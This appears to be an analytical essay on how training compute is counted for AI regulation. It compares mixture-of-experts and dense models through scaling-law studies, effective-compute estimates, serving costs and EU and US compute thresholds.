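A formula for models with some frozen parameters, which training doesn't change, contains another trap. Frozen parameters take four operations per token instead of six, so Erben and colleagues give

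(2 × active parameters + 4 × total parameters) × D.

Here "active" parameters are those still being trained, not those chosen by a router. Under the router meaning, the formula would give 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, about 12 times the correct figure. In a mixture-of-experts model, both terms should include only the parameters that a token uses.

Erben and colleagues are less consistent about precision. Their guidance, like the Commission's, counts all operations equally. But for BitNet, a design whose weights take one bit each, they suggest that 6ND could shrink to 0.16ND. They get this reduction by dividing the energy of a 16-bit multiplication and addition, 7.66 picojoules, by the 0.20 picojoules of the BitNet equivalent, which compares energy use rather than the number of operations. If regulators accepted this adjustment, a run of 10^26 operations would count as 2.6 × 10^24 and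 fall below even the European threshold.

A developer can also build a mixture-of-experts model by training several models separately and then combining them as experts. Erben and colleagues ask whether ten models of 10^25 FLOP each should count as 10^26 in total. They recommend counting only the largest, although they concede that developers could hide compute this way. Under their recommendation, the combined model would count as exactly 10^25 FLOP, which doesn't exceed the European threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute used to produce existing weights counts, so the total would be 10^26. The Commission's rule is safer, since each of the ten runs produced weights that the final model uses.

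The two also differ on synthetic data. Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate text that could also train other models, while the Commission counts it if the data are private. Both count the compute a model uses to generate material for its own training, which can be most of the total. For AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, generating one move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it about 10^11, so leaving out the generation would have missed more than 99% of the compute.

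As a check, Erben and colleagues want developers to report both an estimate based on parameters and one based on chips. For 23 models with enough published data, the two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The researchers recommend the geometric mean of the two in the main part of the study, but the harmonic mean in its model guidance. A legal rule would have to specify which mean to use, because the two can fall on opposite sides of a threshold. For estimates of 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25, the geometric mean is just above 10^25 and the harmonic mean is just below it.

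*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, warns that technical ambiguities could become loopholes. It proposes seven principles for accounting standards that are hard to game and don't discourage safety work. The Commission's decision to leave out evaluations fits the aim of not discouraging safety work, because a developer close to the threshold can test a model more thoroughly without adding to its compute count.

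### Thresholds as a first filter

Even a perfect count would measure only operations, not risk. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the AI researcher Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, and that current thresholds will probably fail to reduce risk. In *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024), Gupta, Walker and colleagues call the 10^26 threshold arbitrary. They point out that the largest models at the time were all below it but several were above the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the same model could be regulated in France but not in the United States.

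Some of their evidence is weaker than their conclusion. They compare two models that outline objects in images, one with 170 million parameters that scores 81.7 and one with 3 billion that scores 73.4. But the smaller model is a specialist, and the laws apply to models built for a wide range of tasks. They also cite a sparse training method that cut training operations by 200% on average, which is impossible as stated. Their broader point that methods become more efficient is well supported, and it is a problem for any fixed compute threshold.

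Defenders of compute thresholds usually say that a threshold only selects models for closer examination. Erben and colleagues argue that compute is the best measure available before a model is released, because developers can estimate it in advance and outsiders can check it. They would use it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they recommend raising the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. They don't claim that compute tracks risk closely, and they give an example in which a late stage of training improved a model's answers using about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute for the original model.

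The Commission similarly describes training compute as an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", as quoted in Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The remark is about a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose at all. The Commission's examples support it. A model with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP because of its long training, while one with 3.8 billion took only 7.5 × 10^22.

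This reply works better for the EU than for the American states. A European developer whose model exceeds 10^25 operations can contest the presumption by showing what the model can and can't do (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. These two procedures can correct mistakes in either direction, including a mistaken count of idle experts.

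California and New York include a compute threshold in their definitions of a frontier model. A developer can't exempt a model above the threshold by showing that it is harmless, and regulators can't use the definition to add a dangerous model below it, such as one that took 9 × 10^25 operations. California's legislature wrote in its findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose serious risks and that addressing them may require another law. Until then, an efficient mixture-of-experts model could stay below the threshold while matching the capability of a dense model above it.

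## How should a mixture-of-experts model be compared with a dense one?

The fairest comparison for a mixture-of-experts model is with a dense model that performs equally well. The active parameter count gives the right number of operations but understates what the model can do, because experts that are not used for one token help with others. The total parameter count overstates the compute it needs. DeepSeek-V3 should therefore outperform a dense model with 37 billion parameters, while taking far less compute to train than one with 671 billion. Experiments usually find that the equivalent dense model's size is between the active and total counts, but the exact size depends on what the experimenters held fixed.

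### Effective compute

The compute-equivalent gain of a mixture-of-experts model is the compute a dense model would need to reach the same result, divided by the compute the mixture-of-experts model used. The result is usually the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain. Artetxe and colleagues, who call the gain a speedup factor, give an example in which a dense model needs 2 × 10^22 FLOP to score 90% on a task and a mixture-of-experts model needs 5 × 10^21. The gain is four, so the mixture-of-experts model's effective compute is 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

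In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the idea at the Chinese company Ant Group by training a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model on the same trillion tokens. The dense model had 6.11 billion parameters. The mixture-of-experts model, Ling-mini-beta, had 17.5 billion parameters and used 0.855 billion of them per token.

6 × 6.11 × 10^9 × 10^12 = 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP (dense),

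6 × 0.855 × 10^9 × 10^12 = 5.1 × 10^21 FLOP (mixture of experts).

The two models' final losses were within about 0.01 of each other, so the gain was 7.1. Ling-mini-beta averaged slightly higher than the dense model across the benchmarks, 45.5 to 44.0, but scored lower on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, 35.7 to 48.0. The gain would be smaller against the best possible dense model. Under the same paper's fitted rules, 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP would produce a better dense model if the model were about three times as large and trained on a third of the tokens.

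Laboratories use the gain to choose designs. Ant Group chose the number and size of experts in Ling-mini-beta, a pilot for its Ling-2.0 models, using a formula that predicted a gain above seven. Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, called for new evaluations after each fourfold increase in effective compute. Forecasters use effective compute to combine larger training runs and better methods in one number. If training runs grow fourfold while methods become three times as efficient, effective compute grows twelvefold.

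### Early results with a fixed number of tokens

Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained 168 models at DeepMind, with up to 512 experts per layer and usually one expert per token. Every model processed 130 billion tokens, whatever its size. The researchers then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from quantities such as model size, and used it to define an "effective parameter count", the size of the dense model with the same loss. Since all the models saw equally many tokens, dividing this count by the active parameters gives the compute-equivalent gain. With 128 experts and the best of the three routing methods, the published coefficients give:

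| Active parameters | Equivalent dense model | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 15 million | 126 million | 8.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.6 billion | 3.6 |
| 37 billion | 70 billion | 1.9 |
| 937 billion | 937 billion | 1 |

The last two rows are extrapolations far beyond the trained models. For the other two routing methods, the predicted gain disappears at about 85 billion active parameters. Clark and colleagues warned that these cut-offs depend heavily on the number of training tokens and would probably rise with more tokens.

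Artetxe and colleagues also fixed the number of training tokens, at 300 billion, and gave all their mixture-of-experts models 512 experts per expert layer. On text similar to the training data, these models matched dense ones trained with 8 to 16 times as much compute. On the Pile, a collection of text from 22 varied sources, they matched dense models trained with about four times as much compute when the dense models used 2 to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, and about twice as much when the dense models used 3 × 10^22. Fine-tuning, or further training on one task, could reverse the ranking. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, fine-tuning raised the score of a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters from 58.4% to 74.1%, but lowered that of the comparable mixture-of-experts model, with 207 billion parameters in total, from 70.5% to 42.2%.

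Both studies found that the gain shrinks as models grow. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the fixed number of tokens. Compared with a dense model, a mixture-of-experts model learns more slowly at first and, at a given compute budget, does best with fewer active parameters and more tokens. If every model gets the same number of tokens, larger models get fewer per parameter, which hurts mixture-of-experts models more than dense ones.

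### Letting the number of tokens vary

Later experiments support this explanation. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) trained 270 models with up to 5 billion parameters for *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, varying the active parameters, the tokens and the number of experts. According to their scaling law, the best dense model for 10^21 FLOP of training has 5.7 billion parameters and is trained on 29 billion tokens. With 16 experts and the same compute, the best model has 3.3 billion active parameters and is trained on 51 billion tokens. When each design uses its own best split between parameters and tokens, the saving from using experts grows with both the scale of training and the number of experts.

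Abnar and colleagues at Apple fixed the training compute and varied the model's size and sparsity. At every compute budget they tried, sparser models reached a lower loss, and the benefit didn't weaken as budgets grew. On most kinds of test, the loss predicted a model's score regardless of sparsity. On reading comprehension, though, sparser models did worse than denser ones with the same loss, possibly because they do less arithmetic per token. When the models wrote out intermediate reasoning steps, which adds arithmetic, mixture-of-experts models improved more than dense ones with similar numbers of active parameters.

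Tian and colleagues measured the gain itself most directly. They trained over 300 models and kept the operations per token constant while varying the pool from 2 to 256 experts. Loss fell all the way to the sparsest setting, in which a token used 0.8% of the experts. Their fitted formula also makes the gain grow with compute. For small experts of about the best size, it reduces to

gain = (A + 0.0163)^−(0.0761 × log C − 1.025),

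where A is the share of experts in use, C the training compute and the logarithm is to base 10. With 3.1% of experts in use, the gain is 4.6 at 10^20 FLOP and 7.2 at 10^22. At 10^24 it would be 11.5, but the models behind the formula used at most 3 × 10^20, and Ling-mini-beta was the only large test.

Whether the gain grows with scale depends on the shapes of the two loss curves. Suppose loss falls as a power of compute, αC^−β, where C is compute. If experts only lower α, the percentage reduction in compute needed to reach a given loss is the same at every scale. If they also raise β, the reduction grows with scale. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical paper, examines when extra experts mainly change the constants rather than the exponents.

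Developers now train larger models on more tokens. For models trained this way, the evidence suggests that the gain from mixture-of-experts over dense models increases with model size. However, none of these experiments comes near the 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP used to train leading models, so any estimate of the gain at that scale is an extrapolation.

### Equal total parameters

A stricter test is to give the dense model as many parameters as the mixture-of-experts model has in total. The dense model has the apparent advantage of using all of them for every token, but at equal compute, the mixture-of-experts model can process more tokens, which can outweigh that advantage. Ludziejewski and colleagues trained models with 1.1 billion total parameters on equal compute, and the versions with two and four experts beat the dense one while using 36% and 61% fewer operations per token, respectively.

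Li, Lo and colleagues (2026) also equalised the data in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*. They trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion parameters and more than 50 with about 7 billion. At both sizes, models that used about 20% of their parameters per token did best and beat the dense model. At 2 billion parameters, the dense model needed 65 billion tokens to use up the compute budget, while the mixture-of-experts models needed between 114 and 541 billion. To equalise the data, the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter models repeatedly on the same text, which made them only slightly worse.

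This last result may depend on how often the text repeats. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* reports that mixture-of-experts models overfit more than dense ones when data is repeated, learning the particular text at the expense of general patterns. Its largest model had 8.5 billion total parameters, so neither study settles the question for leading models.

The best share of 20% is compatible with the finding that sparser is always better, because it applies when total parameters are fixed. Making a model sparser then leaves it with fewer active parameters, and eventually too few. Abnar and colleagues also found a best sparsity under this condition, but theirs rose with model size. Li and colleagues found the same value at both sizes they tested, though two sizes are not much evidence that it is constant. They suspect that Abnar and colleagues' models, trained with about 10^20 FLOP, were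 trained on too few tokens.

### Chip-hours instead of operations

Developers pay for chips by the hour, and sparse models use those hours less efficiently. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, fitted a scaling law to roughly 150 training runs at Amazon and combined it with a model of how fast a cluster can train each design. Counting only operations, they found, like Abnar and Tian, that loss kept falling up to the sparsest models in their range, in which about 98% of parameters were idle. But chips must send tokens to the chips that hold the chosen experts, and each expert receives a batch too small to use the arithmetic units well. On 512 chips, the sparsest design would take 1.7 times as long per useful operation as the least sparse one.

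If a mixture-of-experts model needed a seventh of the operations but each took 1.7 times as long, it would cut chip-hours by a factor of only about four. Sarkar and colleagues worked out the best design for 256 of NVIDIA's B200 chips running for 20 days. That design has 14.5 billion active parameters, leaves 95.6% of its parameters idle and performs 1.23 × 10^23 useful operations at 12.4% utilisation. A denser design could perform 1.94 × 10^23 in the same time and still end with a higher loss. Across the clusters and training times they considered, the best share of idle parameters was between about 91.5% and 96.3%.

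They also trained four of the designs, the largest with 250 billion total parameters. Their model had correctly predicted how the four would rank by utilisation. One design led another for most of training when they plotted loss against operations, but fell behind much earlier when they plotted it against chip time. The margins were narrow, and the researchers present the results as early validation. With very large numbers of experts, according to *MoRE*, the work of scoring every expert for every token and moving those scores through memory can also grow until it cancels the benefit.

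The table shows how much the answer depends on what the researchers held equal:

| Study | Held equal | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | Tokens | Gain shrinks as models grow |
| Artetxe and colleagues | Tokens | Gain of about 4, falling to 2, on varied text |
| Abnar and colleagues | Training compute | Sparser is better at every budget |
| Tian and colleagues | Compute and operations per token | Gain grows with compute, to about 7 at 10^22 FLOP |
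| Ludziejewski and colleagues | Compute, and total parameters in one test | Saving grows with scale, and experts can win even at equal size |
| Li and colleagues | Compute, total parameters and data | Best with about 20% of parameters active |
| Sarkar and colleagues | Chip-hours | Best with about 91.5–96.3% of parameters idle |

### Rules of thumb for an equivalent dense model

A common shortcut takes the geometric mean of the two parameter counts, √(active × total). For DeepSeek-V3 this gives √(37 × 671), or about 158 billion. Three models with published comparisons provide a test:

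| Model | Active (billions) | Total (billions) | Geometric mean (billions) | Dense model with similar results (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE | 2.8 | 16 | 6.7 | 7 |
| Ling-mini-beta | 0.855 | 17.5 | 3.9 | 6.1 |
| Largest model of Artetxe and colleagues, no examples in the prompt | 9 | 1,100 | 100 | about 28 |
| The same model, with examples in the prompt | 9 | 1,100 | 100 | about 8 |

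The rule works well for DeepSeekMoE, a small model from DeepSeek, but its estimate is more than a third too low for Ling-mini-beta and several times too high for the 2021 model. The last two dense sizes are interpolations. Without examples in the prompt, the 2021 model averaged 75.0% on six tasks, between a dense model with 13 billion parameters (74.2%) and GPT-3 with 175 billion (76.9%). With examples, it scored between dense models with 6.7 billion and 13 billion parameters on three of those tasks, so its inactive experts seem to have added almost nothing.

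*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) compares mixture-of-experts and dense models by the accuracy of a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal values, in this case to tell true statements from false ones. Only two of the mixture-of-experts models had dense relatives to compare with. For both, probe accuracy matched that of a dense model whose size was closer to the total than the active parameter count on a logarithmic scale, and so above the geometric mean of the two counts. One of these models has 34.7 billion total and 3 billion active parameters, which gives a geometric mean of about 10 billion. However, detecting truth with a probe is a narrow task and may depend more on stored knowledge than most tasks do.

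The rule also ignores the amount of training compute. When both models are trained on the same tokens, it implies a gain of √(total ÷ active) at any level of compute, which is 4.3 for DeepSeek-V3. The full formula of Tian and colleagues, extrapolated to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, gives a gain of about 12, making DeepSeek-V3 equivalent to a dense model with 440 billion parameters. The two estimates differ by a factor of almost three, and no one has published the dense training runs needed to choose between them.

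Two models with the same parameter counts can also divide their arithmetic differently between experts and attention. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts* that the best ratio of expert to attention operations rises with compute, and rises faster in less sparse models. Tian and colleagues found that the division made little difference when attention took 20% to 50% of the operations. The geometric mean is acceptable for a rough guess about a recent model, preferably with a range of at least a factor of two either way.

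### What each kind of model costs to serve

A sparse model costs more to serve than a dense one with the same active parameters, because all its experts occupy memory. At 8 bits per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, so it needs at least nine 80-gigabyte H100s. A dense model with 37 billion parameters does about the same arithmetic per token and fits on one H100.

The best design can depend on the memory limit. According to the scaling law of Ludziejewski and colleagues, the best choice for a training budget of 10^23 FLOP is a dense model if it has to run on a 24-gigabyte graphics card, a model with 8 experts for a single H100, and one with 32 or more for a machine with eight H100s.

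Chips also have to read the parameters from memory, and a larger batch uses more of the experts. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) gives the expected number of experts in use for a batch of b tokens as

n × (1 − (1 − 1/s)^b),

where n is the number of experts and s is n divided by the number chosen per token. For a layer like those in DeepSeek-V3, with 256 routed experts and eight chosen, this gives:

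| Tokens in the batch | Experts read | Share of all experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3% |
| 8 | 57 | 22% |
| 32 | 163 | 64% |
| 100 | 245 | 96% |

The formula assumes that tokens choose experts independently. The MoE-CAP benchmark measured 18% for eight requests, which suggests that real choices overlap somewhat. With a hundred tokens in the batch, the chips read almost the whole model at each step but still do only eight experts' worth of arithmetic per token.

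According to Epoch AI, a sparse model costs about as much to run as a dense one with the same active parameters when arithmetic is the limit, as it is when processing long prompts or generating replies slowly in large batches. To generate replies quickly, an operator has to split the model over more chips, which then spend time communicating. Keeping that delay short requires smaller batches, below about 300 tokens on an H100. At that size, memory is the limit and the advantage of having few active parameters disappears.

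Sparse models still have other advantages over dense ones of the same total size. They tend to have fewer layers, which chips must process one after another, and they often send less data between chips. Using the leaked design of GPT-4, Epoch AI estimated the dense model that would match it on each cost:

| Cost | Equivalent dense model |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 275 billion |
| Attention | 300 billion |
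| Layers processed in sequence | 400 billion |
| Data sent between chips | 635 billion |
| Reading parameters from memory | 1.8 trillion |

For fast replies to short prompts, Epoch AI gives memory half the weight and splits the rest between layers and data transfer, a weighting that is a matter of judgement. The weighted geometric mean is about 950 billion parameters, compared with 275 billion active parameters and roughly twice the mean in total. As a rule of thumb, a model that uses one expert in eight costs as much to serve this way as a dense model half its total size. For a model that uses one in four, the equivalent dense model is 65% of its total size. Epoch AI gives no such rule for long texts, because the details of the attention design matter more than the model's size.

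These figures describe cost, not ability. The geometric mean of GPT-4's reported active and total parameter counts is about 710 billion. By these two rough rules, GPT-4 would cost more to serve quickly than a dense model of equal ability, even though it was much cheaper to train.

### Should compute thresholds allow for sparsity?

The same number of training operations produces more capability in a sparser model. By the geometric-mean rule, training with 10^25 FLOP would be equivalent to 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP of dense training for a model with GPT-4's reported ratio of total to active parameters, 4.3 × 10^25 with DeepSeek-V3's ratio and 5.3 × 10^25 with MAI-Base-1's. The European threshold is based on the number of operations, so all three models would be the same distance from it.

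The argument for adjusting the count is that thresholds are meant to pick out the most capable models. DeepSeek-V3's operation count is well below the European threshold, but its effective compute would be above it, at 1.4 × 10^25 by the geometric mean or about 4 × 10^25 by the formula of Tian and colleagues. If the gain from sparsity also grows with compute, an unadjusted count understates the effective compute of the largest sparse models most. Developers can also design around an unadjusted threshold by adding experts, which raises capability but barely changes the operation count.

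The gain is hard to use because, unlike the number of operations, it can't be calculated from the training run alone. The gains of Artetxe and colleagues' models ranged from 2 to 16, depending on the test text. A regulator would have to choose one test and one dense reference, since a developer could otherwise choose the comparison that gave the smallest gain. Measuring the gain directly for a training run near 10^25 FLOP would require a dense run several times as large. *MoRE* describes mixture-of-experts as the dominant design for leading models, so suitable dense references are also becoming rare.

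Regulators could avoid the measurement by writing a formula such as √(total ÷ active) into the rules. Developers know both counts before training begins, and the formula is less crude than counting total parameters. But it would have overstated the 2021 model's ability several-fold, and developers could change their designs to suit it. It would also adjust only for sparsity, although better data and training methods also increase the capability gained from each operation.

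Lowering the threshold itself would account for every kind of improvement at once and keep the count easy to check. It would also cover dense models that are less capable than the sparse ones it was meant to cover. This is less of a problem in the EU, where a developer can contest the classification, than in California or New York. Estimates of the gain for a single model differ by a factor of three, so regularly reviewing the threshold is more defensible for now.
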